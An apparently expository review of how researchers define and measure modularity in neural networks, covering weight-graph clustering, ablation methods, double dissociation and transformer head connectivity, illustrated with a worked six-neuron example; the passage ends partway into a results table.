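# Functional modules and task-specific subnetworks in the weights of trained neural networks

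## What a module in a neural network could be

An artificial neural network consists of units, called neurons, and connections between them. Each neuron has a number, its activation, and each connection has a strength, its weight. A neuron computes its activation by multiplying every incoming activation by the weight of its connection and adding up the products. Usually it then applies a fixed nonlinear rule, such as turning negative sums into zero. The neurons form layers, with an input layer for the data, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer for the answer. Training sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them in many small steps that lower the network's error on examples.

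Training usually only lowers the error, so it leaves open how the finished network divides its work. One set of weights might add while another multiplies, or every weight might contribute a little to both, so that no part has a job anyone could state. A module is a part that one can treat as a separate unit, but researchers mean different things by "separate". In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) compared modularity to artistic beauty, which everyone considers important although "nobody can say exactly what it means".

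One reason to look for modules is that an analyst could inspect each one and combine the results into an account of the whole network (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*). Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) argue in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* that single neurons are poorly suited to this because there are too many of them and few mean anything in isolation.

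Modules would also make it possible to change one ability without affecting the others. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off as few as five attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Performance on the target ability fell by up to 60%, while unrelated abilities remained largely intact. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead created the separation by training a model so that chosen knowledge, such as knowledge of biology, collects in dedicated weights. They then set those weights to zero.

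Modules may also help a network generalise to new combinations. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, consider a network that must compute both a × b and (c + d) × e. If the network uses one multiplier for both expressions, the multiplier learns from both, and since c + d covers a wider range than a does, the network should also be able to compute a × b for larger values of a than those in its training data. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) supports this idea with a network that had built-in modules and generalised to unseen combinations of inputs, which a fully connected network did not. Because a designer put those modules there, the result doesn't show whether ordinary training produces any.

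### A network of six neurons

A network small enough to check by hand makes the different meanings of "modular" easier to tell apart. It has two inputs, a and b, two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and two outputs, o1 and o2. The weights a-h1, b-h2, h1-o1 and h2-o2 are 3. The four cross weights, a-h2, b-h1, h1-o2 and h2-o1, are 1. Each neuron simply adds up what reaches it, so

h1 = 3a + b and h2 = a + 3b,

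o1 = 3h1 + h2 = 10a + 6b and o2 = h1 + 3h2 = 6a + 10b.

Removing a weight means setting it to zero. Without a-h2, for example, o1 changes from 10a + 6b to 9a + 6b. Removing a neuron means, in the simplest case, setting its activation to zero, which has the same effect as removing every weight that leads out of it. Without h2, o1 is 9a + 3b and o2 is 3a + b.

A weight mask is a list of zeros and ones, here eight of them, that specifies which weights to keep. The kept weights form a subnetwork. Researchers can write a mask by hand or learn one by training. The mask that keeps the four weights of 3 leaves a subnetwork with o1 = 9a and o2 = 9b. The inverted mask keeps only the cross weights, which give o1 = a and o2 = b. These are the same two functions at a ninth of the strength, so a subnetwork can compute a function without being the only part of the network that does.

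### Wiring, specialisation and reuse

Sometimes "modular" describes how a network's neurons are connected. Filan and colleagues treat the neurons as points and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the lines between them, and ask whether the points fall into groups, with strong lines inside each group and weak lines between groups. This test uses only the weights, not the data or the network's behaviour. The six-neuron network divides well into {a, h1, o1} and {b, h2, o2}. Lines inside these groups carry 12 of the 16 units of weight, and the normalised cut, which is low when little weight crosses between groups, is 0.5.

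The word "module" can also describe function. A network shows specialisation when different functions rely on different parts of it. For Csordás and colleagues, a module is a set of weights responsible for a particular function, and specialisation is a matter of degree. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an ideal case in which the overall task needs every sub-task, a single group of neurons carries out each sub-task, and no group carries out more than one. Real networks can at best approach this ideal. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, use a looser definition that requires only components that are partially independent and still interact.

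Reuse is the further claim that a network uses the same part whenever different places or tasks require the same function.

Divided wiring does not guarantee specialisation. Suppose someone uses the six-neuron network to obtain the sum and the difference of its inputs, by adding and subtracting the outputs:

o1 + o2 = 16(a + b) and o1 − o2 = 4(a − b).

Removing h1 changes the first quantity to 4a + 12b and the second to −2a − 6b, which are both wrong. Removing h2 also makes both quantities wrong. Although the wiring has two clear groups, each function needs both groups.

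Parts of a trained network can be structurally separate without specialising much in function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two densely wired halves with few connections between them, and found only weak specialisation until the halves were almost disconnected. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise warns that separating parts in the architecture does not ensure that they acquire meaningful roles.

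The sum and the difference can still be separated, however. The combination h1 + h2 equals 4(a + b) and carries only the sum, while h1 − h2 equals 2(a − b) and carries only the difference. No single neuron shows this separation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, make the general point that a computation can be modular even if individual neurons lack specialised roles.

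Specialisation, for its part, does not guarantee reuse. Take the same network with the same weights and use it as two channels, one that carries a to o1 while b is zero, and one that carries b to o2 while a is zero. With an input of 1, the outputs are:

| | a to o1 | b to o2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 10 | 10 |
| Without h1 | 1 | 9 |
| Without h2 | 9 | 1 |

Each channel depends mainly on its own hidden neuron, so the network now counts as specialised, although nothing inside it has changed since the example of the sum and the difference. Whether it counts as specialised depends on which functions one asks about, so a claim of functional modularity is incomplete unless it names them. But both channels multiply a number by ten using separate weights, so the network duplicates this operation instead of reusing it.

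A lack of reuse is not always a fault. If two different numbers arrive at the same moment, one multiplier cannot process both in a single pass, so Csordás and colleagues give such a network one problem at a time when they test for reuse. Reuse alone also doesn't mean much, because a network in which every function relies on every weight uses the same part, the whole network, for the same function each time. Csordás and colleagues also distinguish reuse from composition, the combining of parts into a larger solution, since a network can compose its parts correctly and still contain duplicates.

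### Measuring overlap

Specialisation and reuse both depend on how much two sets of weights overlap. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of elements that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones. Li and Subramani (2026) also use this measure in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, under the name Jaccard index.

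The channel from a to o1 needs the weights a-h1, a-h2, h1-o1 and h2-o1 to reproduce its full output of 10. The channel from b to o2 needs the other four, so the IoU of their weights is 0. The IoU of their hidden neurons is 1, because both channels pass through h1 and h2. Csordás and colleagues study weights because two functions can share neurons that only carry signals, while the weights that do the computing differ. When both inputs are active, each output depends on six weights. Four of these are common to both outputs, so the IoU is 4/8, or 0.5.

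When one function needs far fewer weights than another, the IoU of the two sets of weights is low even if the larger set contains the smaller one. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set. This ratio is 1 when the larger set contains the smaller one.

Masks can also overlap by chance. Two random masks that each keep a fraction p of the weights have an expected IoU of about p/(2 − p) in a large network. This is one third for masks that keep half the weights and 0.82 for masks that keep 90%. An IoU of 0.8 is therefore far above chance in the first case but no higher than chance in the second.

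### What to put in place of a removed part

Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network's computation to see what breaks. Zero looks like the natural replacement, but it is a value like any other, and possibly one that the rest of the network never receives in normal use. Let a and b each be 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance. Then h1 ranges from 4 to 12, averages 8, and is never zero. For the input a = 3, b = 1, the kinds of ablation give quite different results:

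| Replacement for h1 | h1 | o1 | o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 36 | 28 |
| Zero | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Average over all inputs | 8 | 30 | 26 |
| Value from another input (a = 1, b = 2) | 5 | 21 | 23 |

By zero ablation, h1 accounts for five sixths of o1. By mean ablation, which inserts the average, it accounts for one sixth.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such gaps by distinguishing two effects of replacing an activation. Replacement deletes the information the activation carried about the current input. It can also "spoof" the later computation, by making the network treat the input as a different one or by producing a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion measures how much the part matters, so they search for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model,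 using sentences it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, most of the apparent importance came from spoofing, since the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as values from other inputs.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value on another input, which at least guarantees a value that really occurs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled choice, provided that researchers average the results over many replacements. Mean ablation instead averages the activations first and runs the network once. The two methods agree in the six-neuron network because every neuron only adds, but they generally differ when neurons are nonlinear. Researchers can also choose the other input deliberately, for example the same sentence with different names, so that the replacement removes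 only the information they are studying.

Choosing between zeros and averages for ablation does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with averages, and their findings held. But a weight mask of zeros and ones always sets the weights it removes to zero, which can push the sums that reach later neurons well outside their usual range.

### Double dissociation

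In the table of the two channels, removing h1 mainly harms one and removing h2 mainly harms the other. This crossed pattern is called a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955 in the study of brain injury. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) retraces his argument. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If touch survives, the lobes might serve vision in particular, or both senses might depend on them, with vision more vulnerable to damage. Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, whose touch was impaired but whose sight was not.

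Memory researchers later described a well-known pair of patients. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat short strings of digits but could not form lasting new memories. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but stored new material in long-term memory normally. Saha and colleagues apply the same test to networks, counting two parts as modules if ablating each one impairs its own function and preserves the other's.

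The definition needs care because damage to a single system can seem to meet it. If one system performs two tasks, mild damage might leave one patient at 95% on task I and 70% on task II, while severe damage leaves another at 10% and 40%. The first patient does better on task I than on task II, and the second does the reverse. Davies reports a remedy from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, which is to compare the patients with each other on each task. The severely damaged patient is worse at both, so this case doesn't meet the definition. The six-neuron network does, since the version without h1 does worse on one channel and better on the other.

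A network can show a double dissociation without having separate modules. Davies treats the inference from a double dissociation to modules as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can defeat. For example, two tasks might use the same two modules but make unequal demands on them. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a 1995 network by Plaut that linked written words to meanings. Damaging one set of connections mainly impaired its performance on abstract words, and damaging another mainly impaired its performance on concrete words, though the network had no module for either kind. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the extremes of ordinary random variation.

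Chance is the easier of these problems to deal with in an artificial network. Experimenters can repeat a lesion on many trained copies and compare it with the removal of random parts of the same size and type, as Li and Subramani do. Repetition doesn't solve Plaut's problem, because unequal dependence is a real property of such a network. The six-neuron network also has this property. Removing h1 leaves the channel from a with a tenth of its output and reduces the output of the channel from b by a tenth, so neither hidden neuron belongs wholly to one channel.

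## Clusters in the graph of weights

Filan and colleagues measured how clearly the graph of weights in trained image classifiers divides into clusters. Their paper replaced an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020).

### From a network to a graph

In a multilayer perceptron, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The nodes of its graph are the neurons, including inputs and outputs, and each edge has the absolute value of its connection's weight. The graph omits biases, the constants that many networks add to each neuron's sum.

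A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. Its layers consist of channels, each of which records where one pattern occurs in the image. In the graph, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers, and the weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the kernel that links them. Using the square root of the sum of the squared weights instead gave similar results. Many of these networks also rescale each channel's activations between layers, and the edge weights account for this.

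### The normalised cut

The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees. If W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group X, the normalised cut of a division into k groups is

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ).

In the six-neuron network, h1 and h2 have degree 8 and the other neurons have degree 4. The groups {a, h1, o1} and {b, h2, o2} each have volume 16, and the edges between them have a total weight of 4, so the n-cut is 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5, as given earlier.

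*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that the simpler method of minimising the weight between groups often just splits a single node from the rest. In the six-neuron network, isolating the input a cuts edges of total weight 4, the same as the natural division. Dividing by each group's volume distinguishes the two cuts, giving an n-cut of 4/4 + 4/28, or 1.14, for isolating a.

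Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the k groups at random, and then pick one of the edges attached to its neurons, with heavier edges more likely, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by k. For the natural division above, this chance is a quarter. Most of their experiments use 12 groups. If 12 groups had equal volume and were unrelated to the wiring, about eleven twelfths of their edge weight would lead to other groups, so the n-cut would be about 11.

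### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem, in which a neuron can have any number as its label instead of belonging wholly to one group. It has four steps:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and the normalised Laplacian is D⁻¹L. Given a list with one number per neuron, the normalised Laplacian replaces each number with its difference from the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers.
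2. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix, the lists that it merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Keep the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. In these lists, strongly connected neurons tend to have similar numbers.
3. Use each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
4. Group nearby points with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

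For the six-neuron network and k = 2, one eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, with eigenvalue 0. The other is 1 for a, h1 and o1 and −1 for b, h2 and o2. At a, the neighbours' weighted average is (3 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/4 = 0.5, which differs from a's own value of 1 by 0.5. Dividing this difference by the neuron's own value gives 0.5 for every neuron, so the eigenvalue is 0.5. The two groups fall on two separate points, and k-means recovers the natural division.

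Von Luxburg warns that the algorithm is not guaranteed to find a division close to the best one, so the n-cut of the division it finds may be higher than the lowest possible value.

### Why compare a network with its shuffles

A low n-cut can result from uneven weights alone. If a layer has a few strong weights and many weak ones, some grouping will probably keep many of the strong weights within clusters, wherever they are in the layer. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the trained weights at random within each layer and cluster the shuffled network. They call a network more clusterable in the absolute sense when its n-cut is lower, and clusterable in the relative sense when its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled versions.

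Suppose a shuffle of the six-neuron network's first layer makes both of a's weights 3 and both of b's weights 1. The division into {a, h1, o1} and {b, h2, o2} now cuts edges with a total weight of 6, and the volumes are 18 and 14. Its n-cut is 6/18 + 6/14, or about 0.76, and no other division has a lower one. Spectral clustering misses this division because each input now connects equally to h1 and h2, which gives both inputs the value 0 in the eigenvector that separates the groups. K-means then puts both inputs in the same group, and the n-cut is 0.8.

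Each layer of this network has six distinct arrangements of its weights, so the network has 36 in all. The lowest possible n-cut is 0.5 for six of these arrangements, 0.58 for eight, 0.76 for sixteen and 1 for the other six. None has a lower n-cut than the original, but one in six matches it, so the comparison is only weak evidence of anything beyond chance. A large network has far more arrangements, so the comparison can give much stronger evidence. Filan and colleagues usually drew 50 shuffles per network, and a network with a lower n-cut than all 50 has a p-value of about 0.02.

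### Multilayer perceptrons

The main experiments used perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, its counterpart with clothing. After 20 passes through the data, the networks trained for another 20 while pruning gradually set 90% of the weights to zero. Some networks also trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, or with a penalty on large weights. The L1 penalty is proportional to the weights' absolute values and the L2 penalty to their squares. Before training, n-cuts lay between 10.2 and 10.4. The results on MNIST, averaged over five networks per row, were:

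| Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, pruned | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

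On Fashion-MNIST, too, every network trained without a weight penalty had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions, with or without dropout or pruning. The effect of dropout is surprising, since one might expect it to make neurons rely on many others and so spread the connections out.

These differences are consistent but modest. In networks trained with dropout and pruning, an n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70% of a group's edge weight leads outside the group, compared with 77% in the shuffles and about 86% before training. The 2020 version found similar patterns with four clusters and called its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

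The absolute and relative measures can diverge widely, as in the L1 rows. The L1 penalty produced the lowest n-cut of any unpruned condition, but the shuffles had far lower n-cuts, possibly because the penalty leaves a few strong weights among many near zero, and scattering the strong ones at random creates small groups with almost no connection to the rest.

Small detached groups also made the n-cut misleading for some trained networks. A group with no outside connections adds nothing to the n-cut, however small it is. A network with eleven isolated pairs of neurons and one huge connected remainder would have an n-cut of zero for 12 clusters, even though nearly all its neurons were in one cluster. Some networks trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts near zero for a similar reason. Filan and colleagues retrained them until the n-cut was clearly above zero, so the L2 results describe a selected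 set of networks.

Pruning could explain the relative clusterability of the pruned networks if it left a favourable pattern of connections, whatever their strengths. To test this, Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights, which preserves that pattern. These shuffled networks had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so pruning did leave a more clusterable pattern. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the strengths of the remaining weights also mattered.

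They also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and after pruning their n-cuts matched those of their shuffles, at about 9.3. With 3,000 images and longer training, networks without dropout memorised every label, and each of the ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15. Gradient updates alone therefore did not lower the n-cuts, but fitting arbitrary labels did. Because random labels contain no sub-tasks, this result makes clusters weaker evidence that a network has learned meaningful ones.

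An early negative result came from harder images. The 2020 version trained perceptrons on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, converted to greyscale. Of ten pruned networks trained without dropout, only one had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles, while five had higher n-cuts than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. These networks classified only about 42% of test images correctly, so weak learning might explain part of the difference, but it can't explain why dropout helped.

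### Convolutional networks

The pattern did not carry over to most small convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues trained networks with three convolutional layers of 64 channels on the same two datasets. Without pruning or a weight penalty, only 3 of 20 had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. After pruning, none of the 40 networks did, under any form of regularisation. On MNIST, pruned networks trained without regularisation had an average n-cut of 10.46, compared with 10.03 for their shuffles. However, all ten networks trained with an L2 penalty and no pruning had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, at 8.05 compared with 10.25 on MNIST.

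For VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 in colour, the result depended largely on combining dropout with pruning. With both, the average n-cut was 6.34, compared with 7.98 for the shuffles, and all five networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. When an L2 penalty was added, four of five did. None of the 15 pruned networks without dropout did, and only one of the 25 unpruned networks did.

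Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used 100 shuffles for each and more restarts of k-means, because the clustering was less stable at this size.

| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
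| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

Every network had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its shuffles, but a statistically significant reduction could still be small. ResNet-34's n-cut was less than 1% below the average of its shuffles, yet the shuffles varied so little that this gap was more than 50 standard deviations. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, but its shuffles have n-cuts almost as low, so nearly all of this modularity comes from the architecture and the spread of weight sizes. Comparing n-cuts across architectures therefore reveals little about what training did.

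### Tasks made of separate parts

If clusters arise because different parts of a network compute different things, a task with independent parts should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues built datasets to test this. In the "halves" datasets, each image contains two narrow pictures side by side. In the "same" version, both pictures belong to the same class, and the network must predict that class. In the "diff" version, the two classes are independent, and the network must predict the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. For the "diff" version, a network could process each half separately and combine the results at the end.

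All 20 perceptrons trained on "diff" datasets had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, compared with 13 of 20 trained on "same" datasets. For pruned networks on MNIST, the average gap between network and shuffles was 0.72 in the "diff" version and 0.11 in the "same" version. On Fashion-MNIST the gaps were closer, at 0.41 and 0.35. Pruned "diff" networks had a lower average n-cut than pruned "same" networks on MNIST (8.46 and 8.92) but a higher one on Fashion-MNIST (8.64 and 8.45). The parallel structure may not be the only cause of these differences, because the two versions also differ in difficulty, with test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST of about 72% for "diff" and 94% for "same".

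Convolutional networks apply the same kernels everywhere in an image, which makes it hard to assign different channels to the left and right halves, so the "stack" datasets for these networks put the two pictures in separate input channels instead. Without pruning, 4 of 10 "diff" networks and none of the 10 "same" networks beat all their shuffles. With pruning, none of the 20 did.

Two further tasks gave opposite results. One required perceptrons to compute 512 polynomials in two variables, all sums of the same few terms, such as x²y. A network could compute each term once and combine the terms at the output. All the networks trained without a weight penalty had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions, and pruned ones averaged 8.01, compared with 9.30 for the shuffles. The other task mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. Filan and colleagues expected networks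 trained on the mixture to have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either dataset alone, but the n-cuts fell in between. Without dropout, they were 7.36 for lines, 8.88 for digits and 7.96 for the two mixed across all classes. Independent sub-tasks within each input seem to encourage clustering more reliably than different kinds of input do, but the evidence comes from a few artificial datasets.

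### The number of clusters

Spectral clustering requires the number of clusters to be set in advance. Filan and colleagues repeated the measurements on pruned perceptrons, trained with and without dropout, using 2, 4, 7 and 10 clusters and 320 shuffles per network. Nearly every network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but none of the 40 networks did with two.

The layers probably explain the failure with two clusters. A deep network can always be divided into early and late layers with a low n-cut, because this cuts only the weights between two neighbouring layers. Shuffling within layers leaves the total weight of each layer unchanged, so this division has the same n-cut in the trained network and in every shuffle. With more clusters, the algorithm has to divide neurons within layers, where training can affect the n-cut.

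### What the graph leaves out

Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights, which can decide whether two signals add up or cancel. Change the weights a-h2 and b-h1 in the six-neuron network from 1 to −1. Then h1 = 3a − b and h2 = 3b − a, and the outputs become

o1 = 3h1 + h2 = 8a and o2 = h1 + 3h2 = 8b.

Each output now depends on only one input, whereas before each mixed both. The graph and its n-cut of 0.5 are exactly the same.

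The graph can also change while the function stays the same. Multiplying both weights into h1 by 10 and dividing both weights out of it by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but the lowest n-cut falls to 0.41 and the best groups become {a, b, h1} and {h2, o1, o2}. The same rescaling preserves the outputs of networks that turn negative sums into zero. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have low n-cuts, they first brought the weights around each hidden neuron to a standard scale so that rescaling alone could not lower the n-cut.

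Leaving out biases and data causes a similar problem. A strong negative bias can keep a neuron switched off on every realistic input, but the graph still includes its edges at full weight. Hod and colleagues built an alternative graph from activations, in which the edge between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their activations over a set of images. This graph can connect neurons in any two layers and reflects the network's behavior on real inputs, but it depends on the choice of images, and it again loses the sign because the correlation is squared.

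### Transformers

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, which the graph of single weights describes poorly. The essay *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* concludes that the approach "doesn't really work" for transformers, because attention has no natural description as a graph with fixed edge weights. How strongly an attention head connects two positions in a text depends on the text itself. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, applied spectral clustering to pre-trained models with their own measure of clusterability. They found the clusters "highly enmeshed", so they trained models to be more clusterable.

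Another difficulty is that the heads of a transformer have no direct connections to one another. Each adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, from which later components take their input. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, therefore measures how well the output of one component lines up with the input of another. If W is the matrix through which the earlier component adds to the stream and R the matrix through which the later one takes from it, the strength of their connection is

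C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. For randomly oriented matrices, the expected value of C² is 1/d, where d is the length of the stream, 768 in GPT-2-small.

In an untrained model of GPT-2's shape, only about 4% of head pairs lay more than two standard deviations from chance. In the trained model, counting connections through the later head's keys, which help determine where it attends, 55% of pairs lay that far above chance and 34% that far below it. Training therefore made some pairs of heads more aligned than chance and many others less aligned. The weight graph of Filan and colleagues can't show below-chance alignment, because a low connection there appears only as a weak or absent edge.

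Wang kept the 1,051 connections between heads that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers between them. These joined 133 of the 144 heads into one graph. The Louvain algorithm, which doesn't need the number of groups set in advance, split the graph into five groups of 19 to 38 heads. The algorithm searches for a split that maximises modularity, Q, which is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected if edges formed at random while each node kept its degree. For the six-neuron network, Q is 12/16 − 1/2 = 0.25. For GPT-2-small, Q was 0.283, and it ranged from 0.264 to 0.285 over ten runs with different random seeds.

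Soligo and colleagues found that Louvain suited multilayer perceptrons poorly. Edges in these networks join only adjacent layers, and the groups Louvain found spanned too few layers. In Wang's graph, edges can join any two layers, and every community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the heads most responsible for induction, which means copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Wang had identified these five heads by their behaviour, while the grouping used only weights.

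The Q of 0.283 is harder to interpret. Louvain searches for the division with the highest Q, so it finds a positive value even in a randomly wired graph, and that value can be substantial when the graph has so few nodes and edges. Chance levels for individual connections do not show how high Q would be by chance. That would require measuring Q in randomly rewired copies of the same graph, much as Filan and colleagues compared each network's n-cut with those of its shuffles.

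## Whether clusters of neurons have functions of their own

A low n-cut shows that a network's neurons fall into groups, but researchers compute it without running the network, so it can't show whether the groups have different functions. To find out, they have to change something in the network or its input and observe the effect.

### Early work on groups of similar neurons

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, grouped neurons by a different rule from the n-cut. Neurons in the same layer have no connections to one another, so their method groups those that connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after. In a network trained on data from three independent smaller networks, the method recovered the three parts. It still separated them almost correctly when the experimenters linked the smaller networks with up to seven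 extra bundles of connections, but not with eight or more. Networks with clearer divisions also tended to make smaller errors on new data of this artificial kind, with correlations as strong as −0.61, but the correlation was −0.03 for real statistics on Japanese municipalities.

In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) measured what each group of neurons did, since the connections alone did not show this. They replaced one input at a time with its average and recorded how much each group's activations changed. Then they replaced a group's activations with their averages and recorded the change in each output. In a network that classified ten kinds of simple drawings, one group mainly recognised ribbons. But several groups in the same layer gave similar results, so it was hard to assign each one a distinct role.

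Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, grouped neurons by their profiles, which are their correlations with every input and output. The method starts with single neurons and repeatedly merges the most similar groups, which gives a tree containing every possible number of groups. In a network trained on MNIST, one of the four largest groups responded to images that were black where a 6 has strokes and white where a 7 does. Its activity correlated positively with the output for 6 and negatively with the output for 7. Watanabe acknowledged that there was no way to tell which grouping criterion represents a network best. Any set of neurons has some profile, so a group's profile means little unless it is compared with those of random sets.

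### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues made that comparison, starting from the ideal network described earlier, in which every sub-task is necessary and has its own group of neurons. Removing a group from this network should harm performance, because the task needs that group's sub-task and no other group performs it. Hod and colleagues call such a group important. The group's neurons should also respond to input features that matter for its sub-task, because the group performs no other. They call a group with this property coherent.

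These inferences go from an ideal network to the measurements, and inferences from the measurements back to the network are weaker. A group can be important because it contributes to several sub-tasks. For example, when the six-neuron network computes a sum and a difference, removing either hidden neuron ruins both. A group with its own function can also seem unimportant if the network has a backup or if few test images require that function. The inference to coherence assumes that neurons detect features, and a set of near-identical neurons would count as coherent without doing anything one would call a sub-task. Hod and colleagues accept that the two properties may not match what a person would recognise as specialisation, and they present their tests as a way to find groups that deserve closer study.

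Hod and colleagues trained perceptrons and small convolutional networks on MNIST and VGG networks on CIFAR-10, five of each, and added three networks already trained on ImageNet. They used spectral clustering to divide the neurons into 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks. Since layers at different depths tend to represent different things, they split each cluster by layer. They compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, so that neither size nor depth could explain a difference.

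Two of their four measurements came from lesions, which set all the weights into and out of a group to zero. The drop in overall accuracy measures importance. The range, which is the largest drop for any class minus the smallest, measures coherence with respect to classes. A group that served only to recognise sevens would have a large range, because removing it would lower accuracy on sevens alone.

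The other two measurements used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to excite a group of neurons as strongly as possible. The visualisation score is how strongly the final image excites the group. A high score means that a single image can strongly excite the whole group, which suggests that its neurons process related features. Hod and colleagues also gave this image to the network and measured the entropy of its output, which is low when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

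### Two ways to summarise the comparison

Each cluster has one of 20 possible ranks among its 19 random groups. Hod and colleagues convert the rank into a number p, from 0.025 for a cluster that beats all 19 to 0.975 for one that beats none. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p over the clusters in a network, and its expected value by chance is 0.98. Because −ln p is 3.69 for a cluster that beats every random group and 0.03 for one that beats none, a few outstanding clusters can raise the statistic a lot.

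The effect measure uses the size of each accuracy drop instead of its rank. If removing a cluster lowers accuracy by x points, and removing one of its random groups lowers it by μ points on average, the cluster scores 2x/(x + μ). The effect measure is the average score across clusters. A cluster scores 1 if removing it lowers accuracy as much as removing one of its random groups does on average, 1.33 if it lowers accuracy twice as much, and 0 if it doesn't lower accuracy at all.

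The two summaries can disagree. Suppose a network has two clusters, and μ is 2 points for both. Removing the first causes a 4-point drop, larger than removing any of its random groups does, and removing the second causes a 0.5-point drop, smaller than removing any of its random groups does. The Fisher statistic is (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86, far above chance, but the effect measure is (1.33 + 0.40)/2 = 0.87. The network has one unusually important cluster, but its clusters do not typically matter more than random groups.

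### Important clusters that do not match classes

For clusters found from the weights of the whole network, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Class range: Fisher | Class range: effect | Visualisation score: Fisher | Visualisation score: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
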